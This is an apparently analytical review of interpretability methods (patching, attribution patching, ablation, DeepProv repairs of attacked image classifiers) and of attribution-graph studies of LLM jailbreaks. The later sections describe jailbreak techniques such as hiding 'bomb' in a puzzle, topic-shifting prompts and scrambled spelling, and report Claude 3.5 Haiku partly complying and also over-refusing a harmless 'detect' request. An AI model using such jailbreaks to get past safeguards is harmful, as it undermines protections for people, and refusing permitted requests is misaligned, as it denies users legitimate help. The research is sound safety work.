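Suppose a clean image has logits of 6 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", and the attacked image has 5 and 7. The cat logit minus the dog logit falls from 4 to −2. If patching a unit raises this difference to 1, the recovered fraction is 3/6, or 0.5, and the network predicts "cat" again. Suppose instead that the patch raises the cat logit from 5 to 6 and leaves the dog logit at 7. The recovered fraction is 1 by the cat logit alone but only 1/6 by the difference, and the network still predicts "dog". The difference is therefore the better measure when an attack changes the label. The fraction can also be negative if the patch makes the error worse, or greater than 1 if it overshoots the clean value.

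Ablation and patching can disagree about the same unit even when both measurements are correct. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves this for networks whose units simply add to the output. In these networks, patching measures how much a unit's contribution differs between the clean and attacked runs, while ablation measures how large the contribution is in one of them. Suppose the output is a + b − 3, and a positive value means "cat". Both units are at 4 on the clean image and 1 on the attacked image, so the output falls from 5 to −1. Patching the clean value of either unit into the attacked run gives 4 + 1 − 3 = 2, which restores "cat" and makes that unit look decisive. Ablating either unit in the attacked run, which sets it to 0, gives −2, so the answer is still wrong and neither unit looks decisive.

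### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every unit. Kramár and colleagues point out that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Let a be the unit's attacked activation and δ the step from there to its clean activation. For a smooth network, Taylor's theorem gives

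M(a + δ) − M(a) = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms,

where g is the slope of the output at a, and H contains the second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

patching effect ≈ g · δ.

This is gradient times input, with the change in activation replacing the activation. Two forward passes give δ for every unit, and one backward pass gives g.

The largest part of the error is usually ½ δᵀHδ. If δ doubles, the estimate doubles but this term quadruples, so the error grows faster than the effect. The error is likely to be large in the later layers for attacked images, because the two runs start from almost identical pixels but end with different labels, so their activations must diverge somewhere between input and output. In a ReLU network, the error comes from units that switch on or off between a and a + δ, and a larger δ makes more units switch.

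*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traced attribution patching's error in language models mainly to the layers after the patched unit. The curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times that of the unit's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting only for the unit's curvature produced errors above 750%. The paper instead computes the second-order correction ½ δᵀHδ for the whole network, which takes one more backward pass, and splits the step into several smaller ones when δ is large.

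The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model has to complete a sentence with the correct name out of two, and in the fact task it has to recall a fact.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | With correction, one step | With correction, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
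|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | Too costly |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | Too costly |

On Pythia-410M, δ was so large that a single correction overshot and doubled the error. The error on the fact task is harder to explain. Integrated gradients along the path from a to a + δ, with everything else fixed, add up to exactly M(a + δ) − M(a) if there are enough steps. On Gemma, two different approximations stop at almost the same error, 40.66 and 40.57, which suggests that more steps would not help much and that curvature probably doesn't explain the remaining error. The estimated intervention may not quite match the one that Zhang and Wang measured.

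Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching was the most efficient way to find important units in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights. They worry more about important units with low scores than about unimportant units with high scores, because only the top-scoring units are then checked with exact patching.

They identify two causes of such misses. One is saturation, which often happens in attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each token draws on the others. They therefore recalculate the attention weights exactly and use slopes only for the steps after that.

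The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a unit raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the slopes overstate the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. To reduce this error, Kramár and colleagues repeat the estimate with the gradient through one layer at a time set to zero, then average the absolute values of the results. They also patch random groups of the remaining units to put a statistical limit on the size of any effect the estimates missed.

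Zhang and Wang describe one such miss in GPT-2, an attention head that ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which estimated its effect at less than a quarter of the true size.

### When one unit can replace another

Consider two units that feed the function

f = min(1, a + b),

with a = b = 1. The output is 1, and either unit could produce it alone. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the sum reaches 1 halfway, so each slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second. Integrated gradients therefore give each unit 0.5. The other methods give different numbers because they answer different questions:

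| Calculation | Result | Causal question |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 for each unit | Would a slight change to this unit change the output? |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 0.5 for each unit | What is this unit's share if both rise from 0 together? |
| Removing one unit | No change | Does the output need this unit while the other is active? |
| Removing both units | Output falls by 1 | Does the output need at least one of them? |
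| Restoring one unit when both are at 0 | Output rises by 1 | Is this unit enough by itself? |

An experimenter who removed one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters. That evidence does not justify rejecting the scores of 0.5, because they describe the effect of changing both units together. Gradient times input agrees with the single removals but does not show that removing both would matter.

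The result also depends on the direction of patching. Suppose both units are at 1 in the clean run and at 0 in the attacked run. Copying either clean activation alone into the attacked run gives a recovered fraction of 1, so the two fractions add up to 2. Copying either attacked activation alone into the clean run does not change the output. Attribution patching is exact for a single unit in both directions, since the slopes are 1 at (0, 0) and 0 at (1, 1). But the estimates for the two units add up to 2 in the first direction and 0 in the second, while patching both units together changes the output by 1 in either direction.

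*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes redundancy of this sort in transformer attention. When one attention score falls, softmax gives more weight to other positions. If those positions hold similar information, the output hardly changes and the gradient vanishes. The paper's method, GIM, therefore approximates the effect of changing several scores at once. Zhang and Wang found GIM less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, but they measured accuracy against patches of single components. Because GIM estimates joint effects, its results should be expected to differ from those patches.

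The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests rankings on whole groups of links. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, keep the highest-scoring links of a language model, patch all the others with activations from a contrasting prompt, and calculate

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m is a difference between two logits, N is the full model, C is the model with only the chosen links intact, and ∅ is the model with every link patched. The final score is the average distance between faithfulness and 1 across selections from 0.1% to 100% of the links, so 0 is best.

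*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores links instead of units. A later version, EAP-IG, averages the slopes along a path between the two runs, as *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) explains. The results below are for the version that interpolates between the two inputs:

| Ranking of links | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Llama-3.1, harder science questions |
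|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching, one link at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | Not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

EAP-IG did best on average, though not on every task. Exact patching did much worse than its approximation on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, or that the effects of single links poorly predict the effect of patching many together. They also trained a small model to contain a known set of working links. Exact patching identified these with an AUROC of 0.28, compared with 0.73 for EAP and 0.44 for random scores. A test of attributions on attacked images should therefore patch groups of units as well as single ones.

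### DeepProv's repairs

Ben Hmida and colleagues intervene on attacked inputs with DeepProv, a method that changes activations during the run without changing the weights. It first records how often and how strongly each unit is active on clean and on attacked inputs. It then nullifies, or sets to 0, any unit that is active only on attacked inputs.

Each remaining unit must differ in activation between clean and attacked inputs and have a high attribution from the graph neural network that sorts provenance graphs into clean and attacked. The user sets the threshold for "high" after looking at the distribution of scores. The text gives priority to units that are influential only on attacked inputs, but the pseudocode considers only units that are influential on clean inputs and gives priority to those influential on both.

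The method then shifts each chosen activation a towards a reference value r:

new activation = a − α(a − r).

The reference r is the unit's mean activation on clean inputs or, if its values are widely spread, one of its most common values. The best setting was α = 1, which replaces the activation with r. The printed formula has an extra sign factor, presumably a misprint, that would push an activation further down when it is already below r. Both repairs are ablations rather than patches because a defender has no clean original to copy from.

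Ben Hmida and colleagues then tried each repair and scored it by adding the change in clean accuracy to the average change in accuracy under attack. They discarded repairs that scored zero or less and combined the rest step by step, leaving out any that made the combination worse. This was not enough on ResNet18, because its activations vary too much for a single reference value to work well, so they added a detector and applied repairs only to the inputs it flagged as attacked.

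The table shows ResNet18's accuracy in percent. Each row uses repairs designed for that row's attack. Without repairs, clean accuracy is 87.94%.

| Attack | No repair | Best single layer | All layers | Clean accuracy, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 11.08 | 58.19 | 64.72 | 84.46 |
| PGD | 7.15 | 60.73 | 63.29 | 84.67 |
| APGD-DLR | 2.95 | 25.07 | 26.29 | 85.52 |
| SPSA | 24.03 | 40.07 | 44.18 | 86.04 |
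| Square | 4.14 | 36.06 | 37.57 | 85.21 |
| SIT | 0.79 | 13.31 | 17.65 | 85.91 |

The abstract reports an average improvement of 55% from repairing a single layer. This must mean percentage points, since a relative gain would be far larger. FGSM accuracy on ResNet18, for example, rose more than fivefold. Even so, the figure is hard to reproduce. Repairing the best single layer gains about 31 points on average in this table, about 39 on the MNIST network and about 16 on a smaller CIFAR-10 network. On the two malware detectors, Cuckoo and Ember, it gains 35 and 77 points. The mean of these five numbers is about 40. Leaving out the smaller CIFAR-10 network and counting only the FGSM results for MNIST and ResNet18 brings the mean close to 55.

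The paper also states that deactivating one unit can improve robustness by 20% (again, probably percentage points), but its tables don't show any such case separately.

Clean accuracy on ResNet18 fell by 1.9 to 3.5 points, somewhat more than the 1 to 2% stated in the text, even though the detector should exclude most clean images from repair. On Cuckoo, the best single-layer repair lowered clean accuracy by about 10 points, but repairing all layers lowered it by less than 1.

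Some of the gain in accuracy may not come from recovering the right answers. Attacks push accuracy below the 10% that a network would reach by giving every image the same label. Under SIT, repairs to four different layers of ResNet18 each raised accuracy from 0.79% to exactly 9.99%, most likely because the repaired network gave nearly all attacked images the same label. The malware attacks disguise malware as harmless software, so a repair that made the detector more likely to label any software as malware would also raise accuracy under attack. The larger gains under FGSM and PGD cannot come from giving every image the same label, since accuracy exceeded 60%.

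Repairs designed for one attack sometimes helped against another. The repairs for FGSM raised ResNet18's accuracy under PGD to 65.92%, slightly higher than the repairs for PGD did. But the repairs for SIT lowered accuracy under SPSA from 24.05% to 7.24%, which would be surprising if all attacks worked through the same few units.

The experiments do not show whether the attributions helped to choose the units, because Ben Hmida and colleagues report no comparison with random units or with units chosen by activation differences alone. The second comparison would have been easy, since their algorithm accepts an empty list of attributions. Such controls are more important here because the search keeps whatever improves accuracy, so it might also find useful repairs among randomly chosen units. Ben Hmida and colleagues also don't say whether the search and the final evaluation used separate images,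 and they report no new attacks against the repaired network.

The attributions are also a doubtful guide to causes because they explain the graph neural network's verdict, D, and not the classifier's logit, M. For a unit u, a gradient method applied to the two networks would start from

∂D/∂a_u and ∂M/∂a_u,

which need not be related. Imagine a unit that is active on every attacked image but whose outgoing weights are all 0. The graph network could rely on it completely, yet changing it would have no effect on the classifier. Conversely, a unit that pushes the classifier towards "dog" just as strongly on real dogs as on attacked cats may be useless for detecting attacks, although it contributes to the error. DeepProv's search would reject the first unit because repairing it gains nothing. It could miss the second because the unit never became a candidate.

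### Objections to interventions

A common objection to ablation is that it puts the network in a state that it never reaches by itself. If a unit's value is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, its mean of 2 never occurs, and setting the unit to 2 may change the output because that value is unusual. DeepProv partly addresses this by using common values instead of the mean. Patching avoids the problem for the single unit because the new value comes from a real run, which Mueller and colleagues give as a reason to prefer it. The combination of values can still be unnatural, since the patched unit has its clean value while its neighbours have their attacked ones.

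*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for language models, also rates interventions as stronger evidence than gradients, but warns that they require a lot of computation and can introduce artefacts. A useful control is to patch random units by a similar amount. If that changes the output just as much, the effect is not specific to the chosen unit.

Interventions can also mislead when every value looks normal. Khemais cites research on the "Hydra effect", in which later layers of a language model compensate after an experimenter ablates an attention layer. The measured effect then understates the layer's original contribution. Removing the layer together with its suspected substitutes can reveal this compensation, as removing both units did for min(1, a + b).

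The opposite error can occur when an experimenter patches a direction, a fixed combination of several activations, instead of whole units. Suppose unit u is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the attacked run but has no effect on the output. Unit d affects the output but is 0 in both runs, so it cannot explain any difference between them. Patching along the direction that weights u and d equally moves the attacked activations (u, d) from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The output changes because d is now 0.5, a value it had in neither run. The experimenter might conclude that activity along this direction caused the error, when the patch created the effect. Patching either unit alone would not change the output.

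More generally, causal tests may be too easy to pass. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines tests of whether a network implements a particular algorithm. These tests use a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, swap values between runs and check whether the network and algorithm still give the same answers. The paper proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be aligned with any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. In its experiments, agreement reached 100% on the name task even for language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

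This result is a weak objection to patching a unit chosen in advance, because there is no map to adjust. It matters more for a search like DeepProv's, which tries many repairs and keeps the successful ones. Testing the final repair on new images would reduce the risk, as would running the same search on a network with random weights.

### What the impossibility results rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines a different theoretical limit, on whether a user can infer from a feature's attribution score how the output will respond to a change in that feature. It covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output's difference from the baseline, and linear if a feature that acts independently of the others gets the score it would have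 on its own.

A complete attribution method, whose scores sum to the change in output from a baseline, can give an input the same score whether raising it slightly would increase or decrease the output. For example, let f(x) = x, and let g(x) rise as 3x up to x = 0.5 and then fall as 2 − x. Both functions are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so with a baseline of 0 every complete method gives x = 1 a score of 1 in both cases. Yet raising x slightly from 1 increases f and decreases g. The plain gradient at x = 1 reflects this difference, since it is 1 for f and −1 for g.

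The proof generalises this construction. Whatever a model does near the input, one can change its behaviour further away until the feature gets any desired score. Two models that respond in opposite ways can therefore have the same score, and any test based on that score satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is no better than guessing. The class of models must be rich enough to contain these constructions, as ReLU networks of reasonable size are.

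This is a worst case over all such models, and the methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of several standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. They suggest intervening instead, by changing the feature, running the model again and looking at the result.

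The theorem covers only complete and linear attribution methods and questions about changes near the input, so Sarpong and Commey's description of it, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, is too broad. The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question. If the baseline is the clean original and the question is what happens when a pixel returns to its clean value, the theorem doesn't apply. In that case, the score gives the exact answer for a function of one input, but with many pixels the method still has to divide up their joint effects.

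*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a separate limit. When features carry overlapping information, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. No ranking can then be faithful to all these models, stable from one model to the next, and complete (ordering every pair of features). An investigator explaining one fixed network does not need a ranking that holds for all these models.

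### A direct test on attacked inputs

The following experiment would show whether high attributions mark the units responsible for a changed label:

1. Collect clean images and successful attacks on them. As a comparison, pair clean images of the original class with clean images of the class that the attack produced.
2. For every unit, calculate the attribution of the logit difference, with the clean run as the baseline for the attacked one. Do the same for the clean pairs.
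3. Patch every unit separately, in both directions, and measure the rank correlation between attributions and effects.
4. Patch the k highest-scoring units together and plot the recovered fraction as k grows. Repeat this with k random units from the same layers and with the k units whose activations changed most.
5. Choose all settings on one set of images and report results on another.

The comparison with activation changes in step 4 is the most informative. If patching the units whose activations changed most restores the label just as well, the attributions add nothing to a record of the two runs. The clean pairs matter because a method might predict patching effects well for ordinary differences, such as those between a cat and a dog, but poorly for differences that an attack produces.

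The test is practical for a small image classifier. Ben Hmida and colleagues' ResNet18 graph has at most 1,600 nodes, so patching each one in both directions for 100 pairs of images takes at most 320,000 runs of the network.

No known published study has made the whole comparison for internal units under attack, though one may well exist. Kramár and colleagues did the equivalent of step 3 for language models, as did Zhang and Wang, but both groups used ordinary pairs of prompts. DeepProv intervened on attacked inputs, but without the controls in step 4.

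Two pixel-level studies come close to a causal test because they used attacks whose location is known. *LaVAN* (2018) placed a visible patch of noise over 2% of a photograph, away from the main object, and made the network give whatever label the attacker wanted. The patch causes the error, since the network labels the photograph correctly without it. Yet when the researchers calculated gradients for undoing the attack, the patch was not very salient compared with the rest of the picture. Saturation could be the reason, because once the wrong class is far ahead, a small change to the patch makes little difference, even though removing the patch would correct the label.

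Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, found that standard explanation methods highlight ordinary adversarial patches. They then designed patches that changed the prediction while keeping Grad-CAM from identifying the patch as the cause. The effect carried over to a method that covers parts of the image one at a time, which is itself a simple intervention. They propose such patches as a controlled test of how accurate explanations are, since the experimenter knows where the cause is. Nobody knows in advance which units inside the network are the cause, so the patching effects in steps 3 and 4 have to be used to identify them.

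## Attribution graphs of language models under jailbreak prompts

Choosing which units to patch is harder in a language model than in a small image classifier, because a neuron in a language model typically responds to many unrelated things. Patching such a neuron may change the output without explaining why a jailbreak prompt worked. Attribution graphs avoid this problem by replacing the neurons with units that are easier to label. Each graph describes one run of the model on one prompt.

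### Replacing neurons with features

Besides attention, a transformer has MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons), which contain the neurons and process each token's activations separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders to analyze these layers without relying on the neurons. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP layer, trained to produce the layer's output from its input. A penalty during training keeps nearly all of the transcoder's units, called features, at zero for any given token. The few active features often correspond to something a person can name, such as a word, a topic or a type of request.

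Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to a cross-layer transcoder, whose features take their input from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

a_l = JumpReLU(E_l x_l),

ŷ_l = Σ_{k ≤ l} D_{k→l} a_k.

Here x_l is the running total that the residual connections carry into layer l, a_l is the list of feature activations, and ŷ_l is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP layer's output y_l. E and D are trained weight matrices. JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Letting one feature act on many layers merges chains of near-identical features. In one example, the average path from the prompt to the output had a length of 2.3, compared with 3.7 for separate transcoders in each layer. But the original model may use such a chain, in which case the graph doesn't show it.

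The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. For an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers with a transcoder of 10 million features. The result predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. (They had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident.)

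A substitute that is wrong half the time cannot explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues adjust it separately for every prompt. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder misses:

error_l = y_l − ŷ_l.

If one number in an MLP layer's output is 5 and the features supply 4.5, the error node supplies the remaining 0.5. The adjusted model also keeps the attention patterns and normalisation denominators fixed at their values from the original model's run on the prompt. Attention patterns determine how much each token draws on the others. With these adjustments, the model matches the original's activations and logits exactly on that prompt.

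This match is guaranteed by construction, so it does not validate the features. A transcoder with no active features would also match, because the error node would supply the whole 5. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the two models may reach the same output by different mechanisms.

### Weighting and pruning the links

The weight of the link from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · ∂h_t/∂a_s,

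where a_s is the activation of the source and h_t is the sum inside the target before its threshold. This is gradient times input again, but unlike in attribution patching, it is exact for the adjusted model. With the attention patterns and denominators fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The links into a feature therefore add up to h_t.

Suppose a feature receives input from three nodes. The first has an activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.5, so its link has a weight of 1. The second has an activation of 3 and a derivative of −0.2, so its link has a weight of −0.6. The third is an error node that adds 0.3. The sum is 0.7, and the feature is active if its threshold is lower than that. The graph shows that the second link is negative, which a graph of absolute values would hide. But if the second node had suppressed the feature strongly enough to switch it off,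 the graph would normally omit both the feature and the links that explain why it was inactive. This omission matters for jailbreaks because investigators often want to know why the model did not refuse.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the links into each node and scale them to add up to 1. In the example, the shares are 53%, 32% and 16%, after rounding. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the influence of that path, and a matrix formula adds up all paths at once:

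B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where A now contains the scaled shares. Keeping only the influential nodes typically reduces their number tenfold and the share of the behaviour explained by 20%. A researcher then groups features with similar meanings by hand and draws a simplified diagram.

To test the links, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the original model and measured the effects on other features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. Changes made to both models also had fairly similar effects one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the effects diverged considerably over further layers. A short step in one of these graphs is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain. In their case studies, they usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect,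 which makes a positive result easier to get.

### A jailbreak that partly works

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies attribution graphs to a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt is a request for bomb-making instructions in which the word "bomb" is hidden in a puzzle. The model writes out the word and begins to comply, then refuses at the start of the next sentence.

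When someone asks the same thing directly, the model refuses at once, and the graph shows a plausible reason. Features for "bomb" and "make" activate features for making a bomb. These activate features for dangerous requests, which promote the first word of a refusal. The graph for the puzzle has no such chain. Several groups of features each promote some of the letters in "bomb", and nothing combines them into the concept of a bomb before the model has written the word.

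It is less clear why the model does not refuse immediately afterwards. The graph did not show why because the relevant refusal features were barely active. Lindsey and colleagues searched for such features directly and found two plausible ones, which were about 30% and 10% as active as they were under the direct request. They suspected that the model had identified the subject but had not yet connected it with the request for instructions.

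They tested this by activating a "make a bomb" feature on the word the model had just written. This activated features for harmful requests and could make the model refuse immediately. Activating features that respond to the word "bomb" in more general contexts, over a range of strengths, raised the probability of an immediate refusal to at most 6%. The refusal was therefore probably not just the result of steering the model strongly towards the subject of bombs. However, the successful intervention used ten times the feature's later activation, so it shows that the connection can trigger a refusal, but not that it would have done so at the feature's normal strength.

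The graph also linked the eventual refusal to features that mark the start of a new sentence. When these features were set to zero with attention patterns frozen, as in the graph, the model mostly skipped the transitional "However" and refused outright. It continued to comply when attention was free to respond to the change. This second result is more relevant because the unmodified model's attention isn't frozen, and the graph omits the mechanism behind it. Lindsey and colleagues draw the same conclusion. They also found that the jailbreak became somewhat more effective when the prompt discouraged the model from ending its sentence. This supports the role of sentence boundaries without relying on the graph.

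### When error nodes hide the cause

Jailbreak prompts are difficult for transcoders because they often differ from ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware, written with scrambled spelling, that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, which have no incoming links, so the features behind the refusal could not be traced back to the prompt.

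A failed version of the bomb prompt shows that an incomplete graph can still be useful. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), researchers chose it as a baseline, expecting the model to refuse it for the same reason as the direct request. But the graph contained no features specific to making a bomb, and the verb "make" had little influence. This led them to test a harmless request by replacing "make" with "detect". The model still refused and wrongly implied that the user had asked about creating a weapon.

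Using the graph, the researchers found a pattern of excessive refusal, which they confirmed just by changing the prompt. The graph did not explain the pattern, because most of the input to the harmful-request features came from error nodes. The researchers speculate that the spelling resembles jailbreaks from the model's training, but they found no feature that would confirm this.

Feature labels can also mislead. In the example texts published with these graphs, some features seemed specific to making bombs. When the researchers tested more varied prompts, one of these features responded about as strongly to the word "bomb" in slang and in usernames. Labeling it "making a bomb" in a diagram would wrongly suggest that the concept of bomb-making caused the model's output.

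### Thirty pairs of prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern shared by successful jailbreaks of Llama-2-7B-chat, an openly available model Meta released in 2023. They paired 30 harmless prompts with 30 jailbreak prompts and built a graph for each. Four of the jailbreak prompts succeeded.

They trained a separate transcoder with 4,096 features for each layer, far fewer than the roughly 590,000 per layer in the 18-layer model's largest transcoder. The main analysis covers layers 0 to 5 of 32. It matches features between the two graphs of a pair by cosine similarity, although both runs use the same transcoders, so a feature could simply be matched with itself. Four measures then describe how the attack's graph differs:

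- Graph deviation is the share of features without a match. With 30 features in one graph, 20 in the other and 15 matched pairs, it is 1 − 30/50, or 0.4.
- Safety suppression counts features whose activation falls by more than half. Nothing in the definition requires them to be related to safety.
- Attack emergence counts active features that appear only in the attack's graph.
- Path rerouting takes the 20 strongest paths in the clean graph and averages how much their weights change.

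The weight of a path, A(p), is the product of its link weights, and the change is relative to the clean value:

R(p) = |A(p, attacked) − A(p, clean)| / A(p, clean),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A path with links of 2 and 3 has a weight of 6. If the attack reduces the first link to 1, the weight falls to 3 and R is 0.5.

Only path rerouting had a significant correlation with success. The table also gives the results of a second analysis, which covered layers 0 to 15 with the same prompts:

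| Measure | Correlation, layers 0–5 | 95% interval | p | Correlation, layers 0–15 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph deviation | 0.210 | 0.010 to 0.483 | 0.264 | −0.119 | 0.532 |
| Safety suppression | −0.127 | −0.227 to −0.003 | 0.503 | −0.180 | 0.341 |
| Attack emergence | 0.163 | −0.070 to 0.605 | 0.389 | −0.111 | 0.561 |
| Path rerouting | 0.461 | 0.189 to 0.722 | 0.010 | 0.213 | 0.258 |

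According to the paper's caption, only the interval for path rerouting excludes zero, but the intervals for graph deviation and safety suppression do too. The p-values for those two measures are far from significant, which contradicts their intervals. With only four successes, neither the intervals nor the p-values are very reliable.

The correlation also depends on how those four attacks were classified. In the attack with the highest rerouting (1.49), the reply opens by describing the model as responsible and ethical, which sounds like the start of a refusal. Wagle and colleagues generated only ten tokens for the main test, but they report that longer replies went on to give technical content. If this attack were counted as a failure, the correlation would fall to about 0.32 (p ≈ 0.09).

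### What path rerouting measures

All four successful attacks were among 11 prompts that move from a harmless topic to a harmful one through a linking idea. Within this group, the successes had the highest rerouting scores, from 0.88 to 1.49, and the seven failures scored 0.67 or less. If rerouting were unrelated to success, the chance that the four successes would have the four highest scores would be 1 in 330. Wagle and colleagues did not define the group in advance, however, which weakens what would otherwise be strong evidence. They sorted the prompts by keywords and then added a successful attack from the "other" category because it had a similar structure.

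They suggest a threshold of 0.8 for this group, but it would not work for all 30 prompts. The published averages imply that the other 19 attacks, all of which failed, had a mean rerouting of about 0.63, and their spread is too large for all of them to be below 0.8.

The name of the measure is also misleading. If a path in the clean graph lost all its weight, its R would be 1, so abandoning all 20 paths would give an average of 1. Three of the successful attacks scored above 1, so some of the original paths must have more than doubled in weight or changed sign. The measure cannot detect new routes because it follows only paths from the clean graph, yet Wagle and colleagues interpret their result as a new route that avoids a safety mechanism.

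Another restriction is that the links connect only features at the same token position in consecutive layers. A prompt that leads from cooking to chemistry to explosives depends on attention to move information between tokens, so the graph leaves out the step that would connect the topics. It also leaves out the direct effects that residual connections carry across several layers.

### Deeper layers and 500 more pairs

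Extending the graphs to layer 15 reduced the correlation for path rerouting to 0.213. Wagle and colleagues attribute the drop to poor transcoders in the middle layers. They still defend the result from layers 0 to 5, where they describe the graph as consistently accurate, but their own measurements do not support that description. The transcoder accounts for only 21.2% of the variance in layer 3 and 44.0% in layer 5, with an average of about three active features per token in each layer.

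The two analyses also gave different results for individual prompts. Across the 30 pairs, rerouting values from the shallow and deep graphs had a correlation of −0.059, so a prompt with high rerouting in one was no more likely to have it in the other. Poor transcoders could cause this, but the shallow result could also have been mostly due to chance.

A larger test did not settle the matter. Wagle and colleagues ran 500 more pairs, and 42 of the attacks succeeded, more than ten times as many as before. Path rerouting was exactly 0 for every pair. They explain that the two prompts in each pair were about unrelated topics, so their graphs had no paths in common and the measure defaulted to 0.

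The default appears to conflict with the formula, which gives a missing path an R of 1. The program apparently counts a path that vanishes completely as no rerouting, so the larger test neither supports nor refutes the original correlation.

Unrelated topics may not be the only reason for the failure. On average, 714 features counted as suppressed in these pairs, compared with about 3 in the original pairs. Suppressed features come from the clean graph, which doesn't depend on the attack it is paired with, and the two clean graphs shown in the paper have only 29 and 90 nodes. Either the new harmless prompts produced far larger graphs or some setting changed.

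### Different requests produce different graphs

A more basic problem with the paired design is that the two prompts can differ in topic. In one pair, the clean prompt asks about cooking techniques and the attack asks about explosives. Their graphs should differ even without a jailbreak, because the model processes different words and produces different answers. The image experiments avoided this problem because the attacked photograph still showed the same cat.

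Two other comparisons would be more informative. One would pair the harmful request with a plainly worded version that the model refuses, as in the bomb example. The other would use a harmless request with the same linking structure, moving from cooking to chemistry to stain removal. If that prompt produced as much rerouting as the successful attacks, the measure would be responding to the change of topic.

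Some of the other patterns may come from the way the graphs are drawn. In one failed attack, the number of nodes fell from 90 to 33 while the number of links stayed at 80 and their average weight rose fivefold. Wagle and colleagues take this as a sign that the remaining pathways were compensating for lost ones. But they keep only the top 80 links, supposedly per node, and three of the paper's four example graphs have exactly 80 in total, so the number of links probably stayed constant because of this limit.

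Successful attacks also had many more forks, in which one feature links to two others. Each pair of a feature's outgoing links counts as a fork, so a feature with 16 outgoing links has 120 forks. The 112 or so new forks in one successful attack could therefore come from a single feature, so the increase is weak evidence of parallel routes around the model's safety checks.

The same caution applies to the claim that transcoder graphs are 18 times more stable than a gradient method. That ratio comes from average deviations of 3.995 for the gradient method and 0.217 for the transcoders, which are on different scales. Relative to the average, the spread was 46% for the gradient method and 34% for the transcoders, a much smaller advantage.

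### The failed interventions

Wagle and colleagues did test whether the new features caused the harmful replies. For each of the four successful attacks, they set the three emergent features with the largest increases in activation to zero. The model did not refuse in any of the four cases. The abstract nevertheless states that targeted interventions improved the model's robustness, and it refers to experiments on several models, although the jailbreak experiments used only Llama-2-7B-chat. (For a second model, Pythia-6.9B, the paper reports only how well the transcoders work.)

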